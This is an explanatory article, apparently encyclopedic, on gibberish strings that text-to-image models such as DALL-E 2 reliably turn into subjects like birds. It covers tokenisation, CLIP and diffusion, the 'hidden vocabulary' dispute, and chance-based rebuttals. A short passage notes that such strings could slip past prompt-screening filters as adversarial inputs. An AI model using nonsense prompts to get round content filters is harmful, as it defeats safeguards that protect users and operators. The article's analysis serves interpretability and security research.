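# Nonsense words that text-to-image models treat as concepts

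## How an image generator reads a string of letters

Daras and Dimakis reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) that the image generator DALL-E 2 often produced pictures of birds from the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which is not a word in any language.

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The American company OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, followed the same year. A nonsense word is a string of letters that is not a word in any language. People have found such strings by accident, composed them by hand and searched for them by computer. Researchers disagree about why some of these strings repeatedly produce pictures of the same subject. Some suspect chance, while others point to fragments of real words inside the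 string, its general look and sound, or weaknesses in the part of the system that handles text. Each explanation concerns a particular stage in turning the prompt into a picture. The generator first splits the prompt into pieces called tokens. A text encoder then turns the tokens into lists of numbers, which guide a drawing network as it makes the picture.

### Splitting the text into tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model handles as one unit. Models use parts of words because no list of whole words is ever complete. Translation software in 2015 typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle the rest. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch addressed this problem by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. BPE builds a token list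 by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols.

Their sample program uses a tiny body of text with four words in it: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At the start every word is a row of single letters, with a mark (here a dot) for the end of the word. The program counts how often each pair of symbols stands side by side. The letters e and s are neighbours in "newest" and in "widest", which makes 6 + 3 = 9 occurrences. Two other pairs also reach nine, and the program takes the first one it met. It joins e and s into a new symbol, counts again, and carries on:

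| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

After five merges, the list holds ten letters, the end mark and five longer pieces, sixteen entries in all. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose.

The word "lowest" was not among the four words. The program breaks it into letters, applies the five merges in the order it learned them, and ends with two pieces, "low" and "est·". An English speaker would divide the word in the same place. The program doesn't check whether its input is a word, so it processes the nonsense word "lowidest" the same way and ends with "low", "i", "d" and "est·".

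The token list behind DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion works on this principle at a much larger scale, with about 49,000 entries, and it ignores capital letters. Common words have their own entries, and rarer ones are split into several tokens. In *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a reimplementation of the program that does the splitting, "magnificent" is one token and "magnificently" is two. Invented words are also split, as Millière (2022) showed for several, including the bird string, in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. After this stage, the system no longer has the letters, only each token's number in the list, such as 3306 for "hello".

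### How CLIP gives a text its place

The next stage uses CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI published in 2021. An encoder turns its input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) or a list of vectors, called the input's embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

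The training task is to match each image with its caption. Suppose a batch holds a picture of a bird, one of a truck and one of a cake, each with its caption. There are nine possible pairings of an image with a caption, and three are correct. The training program computes a similarity score for all nine. It then treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the three captions as answers, and each caption as a question with the three images as answers. It converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts both encoders to make the right answers more probable. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each adjustment was based on 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones.

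The score is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Let the caption "a photo of a bird" have the embedding (4, 3) and a picture of a sparrow the embedding (3, 4). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A picture of a truck at (3, −4) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so its direction has nothing in common with the caption's. A vector at (−4, −3) points the opposite way and scores −1. Doubling the caption's vector to (8, 6) changes none of these results, because only direction counts.

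Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and real scores between captions and pictures are much lower than 0.96. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) scored 10,000 generated pictures against their own prompts and then against shuffled prompts. A score of 0.15 best separated the matches from the mismatches, so a score that looks small on a scale from −1 to 1 can indicate a good match.

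This kind of training determines the embeddings of texts that resemble captions on the internet, but it does not directly constrain the embedding of a string that appears in no caption. Such a string still gets whatever embedding the trained encoder happens to compute from its tokens.

### One vector for the prompt, or one for every token

CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer, a neural network that passes a sequence of token vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information between positions. In CLIP, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The top layer therefore holds one vector per token, which depends on the text up to and including that token.

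CLIP needs a single vector to compare a text with an image. Radford and colleagues take the top-layer vector at the marker that closes the text, which can contain information from the whole prompt, and convert it into the space that texts and images share. The result is the pooled embedding. The per-token embeddings are the top-layer vectors at every position. The version of CLIP in the first Stable Diffusion models has 77 positions, including the opening and closing markers and the padding after a short prompt, and each vector holds 768 numbers. The per-token embeddings therefore contain 59,136 numbers for a prompt, compared with 768 in the pooled embedding.

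Matsuhira and colleagues describe the pooled embedding as a compressed and less informative version of the row of token vectors. This mattered to them because earlier work on drawing pictures for nonsense words had produced pooled embeddings and then had to convert them into the form that Stable Diffusion takes, which lost a lot of information. It also matters when researchers try to explain nonsense words by measuring embeddings, because two prompts may have similar pooled embeddings but quite different rows. Measuring the pooled embedding is therefore not enough to tell what a generator that uses the row will draw.

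### From numbers to a picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both generate images by diffusion. Their developers added random noise to training pictures and trained a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps, with the embedding of the prompt guiding each step. The two systems differ in how they feed the prompt into this process.

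Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built DALL-E 2 in two parts. The first, which they call the prior, takes the caption and generates a CLIP image embedding, in effect a guess at the embedding that a fitting picture would have. The second, the decoder, draws a picture from that guess. With y for the caption, z for the image embedding and x for the picture, the design is

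P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) P(z | y).

The system draws a random z that suits the caption, then a random picture x that suits z. The best-performing version of the prior generates two candidates for z and keeps the one whose dot product with CLIP's text embedding is larger.

Daras and Dimakis describe DALL-E 2 as conditioned on CLIP's text embeddings, which is correct but incomplete. The prior also takes in the encoded caption alongside the pooled embedding, and the decoder has its own text pathway, though Ramesh and colleagues found that it helped little. DALL-E 2's CLIP was larger than the models in the 2021 paper and drew its training images from a larger pool of about 650 million. OpenAI also trained a separate production version of DALL-E 2 with a modified architecture. Experiments on the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021 therefore test an encoder similar to DALL-E 2's, and their results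 may not carry over exactly.

Stable Diffusion does without the intermediate image embedding. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' own description of the model, it uses one of OpenAI's ready-made CLIP text encoders, which they left fixed. The drawing network takes in the per-token embeddings by cross-attention. At every step, each region of the unfinished picture assigns a weight to each of the 77 vectors and receives the weighted mixture, so that a region on its way to becoming a wing can depend heavily on one token and hardly at all on another. (Not every generator relies on CLIP: Imagen, a rival from 2022, used a large language model named T5 to encode its prompts, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) recounts.)

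### Why every string gives some picture

Someone who looks up "Apoploe" in a dictionary finds no entry. These generators have no equivalent of that result at any stage.

If a token list starts from the characters in some body of text, any character from outside that text becomes a special "unknown" token, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains. CLIP's list avoids this by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and every character in every script is a sequence of them. With a byte-level list, any word can therefore be split into tokens and the unknown token is unnecessary, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. In the worst case, a string is split into very small pieces.

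The text encoder then does the same arithmetic on any row of token numbers and always produces a vector, so it has no output that stands for "no meaning". The drawing network can produce a picture without any text, because its developers trained it to. In DALL-E 2's training, Ramesh and colleagues blanked out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and dropped the caption 50% of the time. CompVis dropped the text 10% of the time for the later versions of the first Stable Diffusion. This training allows classifier-free guidance, in which the network computes each step both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, and it should also strengthen any slight effect a nonsense word has.

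A further result suggests that an embedding can produce a recognisable picture even when it belongs to no actual text. Matsuhira and colleagues took pairs of English nouns such as "armour" and "spider", calculated points between their per-token embeddings, and had Stable Diffusion draw ten pictures from each point. At the exact midpoint, 62% of the 116 pairs gave at least two pictures that showed both things, and each noun, counted separately, appeared in at least two pictures for more than 90% of the pairs. CLIP judged the pictures using the 0.15 threshold, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, many points between familiar words evidently produce recognisable pictures, and an embedding that lands there by accident can do the same.

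Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried a set of deliberately difficult captions and got ten pictures for nearly every one, however badly the pictures fitted. The exception was a caption about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, which DALL-E 2 rejected with a policy warning, probably because it contained the letters "war". The warning came from a content filter, so it does not show whether the system could draw the caption.

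So it is not surprising that gibberish produces a picture, even one of something recognisable. It is more surprising when a string repeatedly produces the same subject, because neither the token list nor the drawing network guarantees that.

### Why the lettering came out garbled

Image generators in 2022 were bad at rendering text. When Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI, it added text to some of the pictures, all of it gibberish. Ramesh and colleagues had already shown the same failure with the prompt "A sign that says deep learning." CompVis listed "The model cannot render legible text" among Stable Diffusion's limitations.

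Ramesh and colleagues offer two reasons. The CLIP embedding may not record precisely how the lettering in a picture is spelled. This is plausible because CLIP learned to match pictures to captions, which seldom depends on the exact order of the letters on, say, a shop sign. Tokens probably make the problem worse, because a generator that receives "hello" as the number 3306 has no access to its letters. It can learn to write the word only from training pictures that show it written out, and it has to learn each token separately.

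The way these systems build up a picture probably also made their lettering worse. DALL-E 2 first drew at 64 by 64 pixels, too coarse for small print, and two further networks enlarged the result without access to the caption. Ramesh and colleagues blame the low starting resolution for poor detail in crowded scenes, and small letters presumably suffered too. Stable Diffusion worked on a compressed form of the picture, an eighth of the full size in each direction, and CompVis acknowledge that the compression loses information.

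The image generator produced lettering that had the shapes of letters and the lengths of words but spelled nothing. Daras and Dimakis copied the bird string from lettering of this kind.

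## The claim that DALL-E 2 has a hidden vocabulary

Daras and Dimakis, of the University of Texas, suspected that the garbled lettering in DALL-E 2's pictures carried information, whereas Marcus and colleagues had treated it as just a flaw. Daras and Dimakis could easily check this by typing the lettering back in as a prompt and looking at what DALL-E 2 drew.

### From the lettering back to the prompt

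The experimenter first asks for a picture that is likely to contain writing, for example "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They copy a word or phrase from the garbled writing in the picture and enter it alone as a new prompt. If the new pictures share a subject, the experimenter takes that subject as the meaning of the string.

Daras and Dimakis call this a black-box method because it requires only sending prompts and looking at pictures, without seeing embeddings or anything else inside the system. Outsiders could use no other kind of method in mid-2022. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* describes DALL-E 2 as still in a closed test phase, to which OpenAI hoped to admit 1,000 new users a week. A black-box method can establish what a string produces but not why. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings are adversarial examples for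 CLIP's text encoder (inputs to which a model responds in a way people would not expect), but they had no means of testing this.

The farmers' picture supplied two strings. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that had been at their vegetables. A prompt for two whales talking about food, again with subtitles, gave lettering that produced seafood. These are the paper's main examples:

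| String | What DALL-E 2 drew | How consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Vegetables, or dishes with vegetables | No figure given |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds, with some flying insects when the prompt also named a style | The most reliable of the four |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs or pests, otherwise mostly other animals | About half the images |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Seafood | No figure given |

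Copying out the lettering takes some judgement, since half-formed letters can be read in more than one way. On his own web page, Daras spells the bird string "vesrreaitars" when he describes the farmers' picture and "vesrreaitais" elsewhere, and he reports birds for both. Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, gives two versions of the whales' lettering, a longer one as the text in the picture and a shorter one, "Wa ch zod rea", as the prompt that produced seafood. These differences may be slips. If both spellings work, the effect does not depend on one exact sequence of letters, as one would expect of a word, since people also understand "vegtables". But it would also give the experimenter some freedom in deciding what the lettering says.

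The paper makes three claims from these examples without distinguishing them. The first is that some meaningless strings correspond to visual concepts. The second is that the text DALL-E 2 draws in its images reveals such strings. The third is that the strings can be combined with each other and with ordinary words, as the words of a language can. The first claim could be true without the second, and the second without the third, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

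### Some strings correspond to a concept

The string that produces birds is the best evidence that any of the strings has a consistent meaning. Daras and Dimakis found it much more robust than the others, and people who doubted the rest of the paper got the same result. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* is otherwise sceptical but accepts that the string always gives birds. The research analyst Benjamin Hilton, the best-known early critic, accepted this too, though his own tests made him suspect chance in most of the other cases. DALL-E 2 produced ten images per prompt by default, so a string that works every time gives ten images of birds, and nothing in its spelling would lead an English speaker to expect them.

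The bug string is weaker evidence. About half of its images showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. The string could be described as a word for "bug" that fails half the time, or equally as a string that usually produces animals, many of them insects. Its success rate is much higher under the second description. Daras and Dimakis named the concept after seeing the pictures, so their figure of one half partly reflects their choice of name.

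It is also unclear how much ten similar pictures prove. In their own tests with ordinary English captions, Marcus and colleagues noticed that all ten pictures for a caption came out in a single artistic style, even though the caption didn't specify one. DALL-E 2 evidently filled in some details that the prompt left open, and did so in the same way for the whole batch. A gibberish prompt leaves almost everything open, so DALL-E 2 may have defaulted to one kind of picture for the whole prompt, without the string having anything like a meaning that it could contribute to a longer sentence. Repeating the same prompt cannot rule this out. A better test, which Daras and Dimakis did try, is to put the string into different prompts and see whether the same subject still appears.

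### The lettering reveals the strings

In the paper's opening example, a prompt such as "An image of the word airplane" often produces a picture with gibberish in it. Daras and Dimakis write that DALL-E 2 frequently produces images of aeroplanes when given this gibberish as a prompt. They conclude that the text "reveals a hidden vocabulary that the model seems to have developed internally".

This could mean two things. The modest reading is that the lettering is a good place to look for strings that produce a consistent subject. The bolder reading is that the lettering means the same as the prompt that led to it, so DALL-E 2 does write "airplane" or "vegetables" when asked, but in a spelling people cannot read. The airplane example supports the bolder reading, and so do "Vicootes" and the seafood.

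The string that produces birds does not fit the idea that a string's meaning matches the prompt it came from. It is the most reliable string in the paper, but its prompt was about vegetables and did not mention birds. The suggestion that the farmers are discussing birds would reconcile the two, but a similar suggestion could explain almost any result. If the string had produced tractors or rain, the farmers could have been discussing those instead. The paper itself makes the more cautious claim that the gibberish has a meaning "sometimes aligned with the text-conditioning that produced it" (the original prompt).

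Some connection between a prompt and the lettering in the resulting image is to be expected. The Decoder points out that the lettering on OpenAI's "deep learning" signs included "Deinp Lerpt" and "Diep Deep". These are misspellings of the requested words, and a misspelled word might produce a picture of the thing it names without any hidden vocabulary. "Vicootes" is harder to explain this way, because it has little in common with "vegetables" beyond its first letter.

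It is also unclear how DALL-E 2 would have acquired a hidden vocabulary. The training that Ramesh and colleagues describe did not reward the system for drawing text that works as a prompt. If the text it draws does work as a prompt, that is a by-product of something else, perhaps of using CLIP both to draw text and to read it. But if CLIP's embeddings record spelling only loosely, a particular string of letters is less likely to be preserved from prompt to picture and back.

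Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that their procedure often fails and the copied text produces unrelated pictures. To find a string that works, they had to try various prompts, pick out parts of the lettering and test each part for consistency, and they stress that finding robust strings takes a lot of experimentation. They do not report how many strings they discarded, and they did not test a comparison group of similar-looking strings that DALL-E 2 never drew. The procedure clearly led them to a few interesting strings, but without such a group, it is impossible to tell whether lettering from the pictures works any better than gibberish that a person makes up.

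### The strings combine as words do

Words in a language keep their meaning in new contexts. Daras and Dimakis tested whether their strings do too, by putting two of them in one sentence and by asking for images of the bird string in different styles.

Given the sentence "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", DALL-E 2 produced some images of birds eating bugs. This is the most striking result in the paper, because it is what we would expect if the two strings mean "birds" and "bugs", and it is hard to explain if they mean nothing. The authors claim only that such combinations sometimes work.

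Even "sometimes" may overstate the bug string's effect, because the verb in the test sentence is plain English. A prompt that amounts to "birds eating" followed by gibberish would probably produce pictures of birds with food in their beaks, and for many birds that food is insects. The pictures would then look right even if the bug string contributed nothing. A harder test would have swapped the two strings or paired the bug string with something that does not eat insects, such as a bicycle.

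Marcus and colleagues found that when a caption names only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always shows all of them, though it often gets the relation between them wrong. A picture that confuses who is eating whom would therefore be weak evidence against the hidden vocabulary, since captions in ordinary English often had the same problem. A picture with no bugs in it would be stronger evidence. If the bug string produces bugs only half the time on its own, it probably won't do much better in a sentence, which would make it much less reliable than an English noun. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* likewise objects that gibberish words do not necessarily combine into coherent images, as they should if they belonged to a language.

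To test style, Daras and Dimakis put the bird string in prompts for different kinds of images, such as a painting, a cartoon and a 3D render. "Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave a painting of a bird. This is evidence that the string itself contributes a subject, because the style changed as requested while the subject stayed the same. It also partly addresses the worry about batches of similar pictures, since the prompts were no longer identical.

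In some styles, however, the string produced flying insects instead of birds, and Daras and Dimakis concluded that it means "something that flies". That is plausible, since many real words are broad, but the tests don't rule out that the string has an unstable link to birds, which a few added words can disturb. A string that means "something that flies" should also occasionally produce bats, kites and aeroplanes, whereas an unstable string should sometimes produce things that don't fly. Adding a style to an animal's English name doesn't normally change the animal, so a request for a cartoon of a bird gives a bird. Hilton reported a much larger change for the bug string when he asked for a 3D render.

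### From "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary"

Daras first presented the finding in a series of Twitter posts claiming that "DALLE-2 has a secret language". The posts spread widely, and within days critics objected that a few strings with uneven results do not make a language. Daras and Dimakis then replaced "secret language" with "hidden vocabulary", the phrase now in the title of their preprint (a paper made public before peer review). Both names were in use by 3 June 2022, when Sankaran reported on the dispute for *The Independent*. Daras's web page still uses the phrase "the DALLE-2 language" beneath the new title.

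The new name, "hidden vocabulary", describes the findings better than "language" does. A language has rules for forming sentences, and the only evidence of such rules was one sentence that contained an English verb. A vocabulary needs only words and their meanings. But the new name still goes further than the examples, because it suggests a stock of words waiting to be discovered, and the paper has one reliable string and a few less certain ones. "Hidden" also implies that the strings had a settled meaning before anyone tried them, and the other explanations disagree on that point.

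The paper later passed review for a workshop on score-based methods, the family of techniques that includes diffusion. Daras and Dimakis presented it as a poster at the workshop, which took place on 2 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS (2022), one of the main machine learning conferences. According to the Score-Based Methods Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2022), every accepted submission received a poster, and the organisers invited a selection to give talks as well. Acceptance is some evidence that the paper was interesting, but not much evidence that its conclusions were right. In the workshop abstract, Daras and Dimakis kept the preprint's careful wording: it "seems" that the bird string means birds, and the other string "(sometimes)" means bugs or pests.

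The experiments are now harder to repeat because OpenAI has removed DALL-E 2 from its programming interface, the service through which developers send prompts to a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of the models that the company is retiring, set the removal for 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck confirms that it took place. The evidence about how the original system responded to the original strings therefore consists largely of what people published while they had access to it.

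### Why a few strings would matter

Daras and Dimakis argue that even if the critics are right about most of the examples and only the bird string holds up, this would still be a serious problem for security and for interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. Their security concern is that someone might use gibberish to get past the filters that screen prompts.

The argument about interpretability is that people trust a generator because they believe they can roughly predict what a prompt will do. They expect "bird" to produce a bird and a meaningless string to produce nothing in particular. A string that looks meaningless but reliably produces birds violates that expectation, so the model must be responding to something in text that people do not notice. Without knowing what that is, nobody can predict which other strings would have a similar effect or what they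 would produce. For this reason, Daras and Dimakis call for more basic research into models "that behave as humans would expect".

This is more pressing because there are so many possible prompts. With a list of about 49,000 tokens, there are roughly 3 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. If only one sequence in a billion billion reliably produced some subject, there would still be about 3 × 10¹⁹ that did, far more than any developer could test. So although Daras and Dimakis found that robust strings were rare, there may still be many of them.

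This argument needs only one firm example, and it does not require the strings to come from the lettering or form sentences. Its practical importance depends on how the system is used. Someone who wants a picture of a bird will type "bird" and never encounter the problem, but a developer who has to promise that a system will not produce certain things cannot ignore inputs just because they are rare.

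In his reply to Hilton, as Sankaran quotes it, Daras set an even lower threshold. He wrote that unpredictable behaviour would be a "massive security and interpretability issue" even if it happened "1/10 times". That is harder to accept, because one in ten is a single picture in a default batch of ten, and even a gibberish prompt has to produce a picture of something.

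## The reply that the mappings are chance and selection

Daras was answering Hilton, who worked at the London non-profit 80,000 Hours and had responded to the original posts with a Twitter thread. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* quotes Hilton as denying that DALL-E 2 had a secret language, "or at least, we haven't found one yet". His best guess was that most of the examples were luck. Anyone who types enough gibberish into an image generator will eventually get several similar pictures from one string, and will naturally post those and forget the rest.

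A single nonsense string would seldom produce a convincing example by chance, but someone who tries many strings and reports only the best results can find one quite easily. How easily depends on numbers that Daras and Dimakis did not report, such as how many strings they tried.

### What a style word did to the bugs

According to The Independent, Hilton argued that the terms of a secret language should work across prompts, including more complex ones that ask for a particular style.

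He first tried the bug string by itself and got many animals, much as Daras and Dimakis had. When he added "3D render", the bugs disappeared and DALL-E 2 drew sea life, or "undersea creatures and rocks" in Vice's account. When he added "cartoon" instead, it drew grandmothers.

Marcus and colleagues judged from published examples that DALL-E 2 reliably followed style instructions, so the result is good evidence that the bug string does not work as a noun meaning "bug".

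Hilton's result is weaker evidence that the string does nothing. The text encoder computes an embedding for the prompt as a whole, so a string could affect the picture differently in different prompts. To test for this, Hilton would have needed to combine the same style words with other gibberish. If "cartoon" plus any nonsense tends to produce grandmothers, the bug string contributes nothing to that prompt. If only the bug string produces them, it has an effect, though not one that should be called a meaning.

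The bird string also gave Hilton inconsistent results, including bugs in some styles. Daras and Dimakis had seen flying insects too and broadened the string's meaning to include them, but Hilton counted them as failures. Both readings fit the pictures because nobody had said beforehand which subjects would count as a success.

But without a style word, the bird string gave Hilton birds every time. He called this "definitely weird" and conceded that there was "for sure something to this". Hilton was looking for failures and had the means to find them, so his concession is stronger evidence than another enthusiast's success would be. He tentatively suggested that the string might resemble a scientific name.

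### A second picture of the whales

Hilton also tried to repeat the discovery itself. He asked DALL-E 2 for two whales talking about food, with subtitles, and this time the lettering read "Evve waeles". When he entered that as a prompt, the pictures showed desserts, footballers and a kettle.

This test went badly for the claim that the lettering reveals a vocabulary. The new lettering had little in common with "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", and it did not produce a consistent subject. Counting the desserts as a partial success because they are food would leave the footballers unexplained. Oddly, "waeles", which most readers would take for a misspelling of "whales", produced no whales.

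Daras and Dimakis had said that the method sometimes yields random images, so one failure does not refute them. But it shows how selection could work. The whale prompt has one reported success and one reported failure, and a reader of the paper sees only the success. Millière, who ran his own experiments on DALL-E 2, says that most of the gibberish in its pictures does not seem reliably associated with any concept. He gives no count, so the success rate is unknown, but his remark suggests that failures like Hilton's were usual.

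### Bach's argument that every string lands somewhere

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) took a position between the two. He accepted that the bird string produced birds ("This is not a hoax") but called its connection to the lettering spurious.

In Bach's account, DALL-E 2 builds lettering from letters and parts of letters and cannot keep the spelling consistent. A user who repeats a request therefore gets a different "secret word" each time, as Hilton did with the whales. Bach regards these words as random strings, but a random string can still "point to consistent regions in the embedding space", and the pictures generated from it will then show the same kind of thing.

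A nonsense string can match a concept by pure chance and still produce it consistently, because the encoder always computes the same embedding for the same string. If that embedding happens to lie among those for birds, the string will keep producing birds as long as the model stays unchanged.

"Chance" can therefore mean two different things. The string may have no effect, in which case a run of birds is a coincidence that more pictures would soon break. Or it may have a stable effect that it acquired by accident, as Bach believes. Repeating the prompt can distinguish the two, and Hilton got birds every time, so the bird string looks like the stable accident Bach describes. His view also fits the grandmothers, because adding a word gives the prompt a new embedding, which need not stay in the same region if no meaning ties the string to bugs.

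Bach is less convincing on the drawing process, which he describes as starting from noise and adjusting the image to maximize its measured similarity to the text. Some earlier generators used CLIP this way, but DALL-E 2 did not. The error doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that each string have a fixed embedding and that the drawing network respond to it.

A more serious difficulty is that Bach also describes the strings as "somewhat similar to what the input asks for". If they are, they are not entirely random. Lettering that loosely resembles the requested word may have an embedding closer to that word's than arbitrary gibberish would, in which case the connection would be real but weak and unreliable. Bach reported no comparison that could settle this. The AI researcher David Ha, who posts as hardmaru, wrote that Bach's explanation agreed with his own experiments, but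 he did not describe them in that post.

### Cherry-picking and closed access

Most people who followed the dispute could not try the strings themselves. Aaron Snoswell, an AI researcher, pointed out in The Conversation that only a handful of researchers and artists had access to DALL-E 2 at the time. He advised readers to be sceptical of any picture they saw on Twitter, because a person had picked it from many the system had produced.

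Picking pictures is a different problem from picking strings. If a string gives two pictures of birds and eight unrelated ones, posting only the birds makes it look reliable. This is unlikely to explain the bird string, because Hilton checked it and had no reason to favor it. It is harder to rule out for "Vicootes", because the paper shows its pictures without reporting how many others there were.

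Snoswell also noted that even users with access could not inspect the model, which ruled out the usual methods for explaining its behaviour. Bach's explanation concerns where "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lay in DALL-E 2's embedding space, and nobody could look that up.

Snoswell thought this might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out", since DALL-E 2 cannot decline a meaningless prompt. But he did not think this was a complete explanation, and noted that removing single characters from the gibberish words appeared to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways. If the strings had no effect, deleting a letter would make no difference beyond the usual variation between pictures. Snoswell gives no figures, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits a stable accident better than a coincidence.

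### Daras's answer

On 3 June 2022 Daras replied with two new examples. The string "tiboer" produced pictures of sport and "doitcdces" produced pictures of students, each in about four of ten attempts. He also conceded much of what Hilton had found. He wrote that the vocabulary seemed robust in "easy" prompts and sometimes in "neutral" ones, but not in "hard" ones. "Vicootes" meant vegetables in some contexts and not in others. He tentatively suggested that the strings leave the generator with low confidence, so that "small perturbations move it in random directions".

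HotHardware takes him to mean that failure on a difficult request doesn't prove the string has no meaning. That is reasonable up to a point, since people also misunderstand a half-heard word more often when the rest of the sentence doesn't help. But "cartoon" and "3D render" are not hard for DALL-E 2 when the subject is a bird or a bug in plain English. If a prompt counts as hard only because the string failed in it, no failure could count as evidence against the vocabulary.

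Daras could have avoided this by using ordinary words to measure how difficult each prompt was. He could have put badly misspelled English nouns into the same prompts, ranked the prompts by how often the images still showed the right subject, and used that ranking to predict where his own strings would fail before trying them. A string would look like a weak word if it failed only in the prompts where misspelled nouns fail, but it wouldn't look like a word if it also failed in the rest.

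His explanation in terms of low confidence is close to Bach's. A string whose embedding lies near the edge of the vegetable region would produce vegetables by itself and something else if the embedding shifted slightly. This would explain the results, but it means giving up the idea Hilton had attacked, that the string keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next.

Daras's remark that even one success in ten would matter makes sense for an adversarial attack, which need not work every time, but Hilton had asked whether the strings have meanings. A low success rate is also hard to distinguish from chance. If one picture in twenty shows sport regardless of the prompt, a batch of ten will include at least one picture of sport 40% of the time.

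So much of the reply depends on whether four in ten is a lot.

### How often four in ten happens by luck

Suppose a string has no effect and each picture independently has the same chance of showing sport. This chance is the base rate, meaning how often a concept appears in images made from nonsense words in general. Nobody appears to have published base rates for DALL-E 2, so the rates used here are assumptions.

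With base rate p, the probability of exactly k hits in ten pictures is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of ten. At a base rate of 10%, the probabilities of no, one, two and three hits are 34.9%, 38.7%, 19.4% and 5.7%. Together they make 98.7%, which leaves 1.3% for four hits or more.

| Assumed base rate | One string gets 4 or more hits in 10 | One string gets 5 or more hits in 10 | At least one of 20 strings gets 4 or more hits |
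|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.006% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.16% | 23% |
| 20% | 12% | 3.3% | 92% |

The last column shows the effect of selection. If one string fails to reach four hits with probability 0.987, then twenty strings all fail with probability 0.987²⁰, or about 0.77. An experimenter who tries twenty meaningless strings and reports the best one therefore has about a 23% chance of a result as good as "tiboer". The number twenty is also an assumption.

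Daras reported two such strings, which is harder to get by luck than one. At a base rate of 10%, the chance that two or more strings out of twenty reach four hits is about 2.7%. With fifty strings, the chance is 13%. His new examples are some evidence of a real effect if the base rates were low and he tried few strings, but almost none if he tried many.

The bird string is different because coincidence is not a serious explanation for it. Even at a base rate of 20%, ten birds in ten pictures would happen about once in ten million attempts, and someone who tried a thousand strings would have about a one in ten thousand chance of finding a string that did this. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, and pictures from one batch may resemble each other more than independent pictures would. But separate users got birds in separate sessions, and if pictures from different sessions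 resemble each other because they share a prompt, then the prompt has an effect. None of this counts against Bach's explanation, in which the luck comes before the first picture is made.

The nearest thing to a measurement of the assumed rates comes from Matsuhira and colleagues, although they used Stable Diffusion and ordinary nouns. In 105 of their noun pairs, the embedding was nine parts one noun and one part the other. For 15% of those pairs, their automatic detector found the minor noun in at least two of ten pictures. For another 113 pairs, with the proportions reversed, the figure was 26.5%. If every picture had the same independent chance of a detection, rates of about 7% and 10% per picture would produce these results. Some of the detections must be real traces of the minor noun, so the true base rate was presumably lower.

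That makes 5% plausible for a single noun such as "kettle", and perhaps generous. But sport is a broad category that includes pictures of footballers, tennis courts and cyclists, so its rate could easily be 10% or more. The base rate also depends on the kind of gibberish. If strings that look like Latin tend to produce animals, the bird string should be compared with other Latin-looking gibberish rather than gibberish in general.

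### Naming the concept after seeing the pictures

The table applies to an experimenter who is looking for one particular concept. A chance match is much more likely when someone types in gibberish and then asks what the pictures have in common, because any concept will count.

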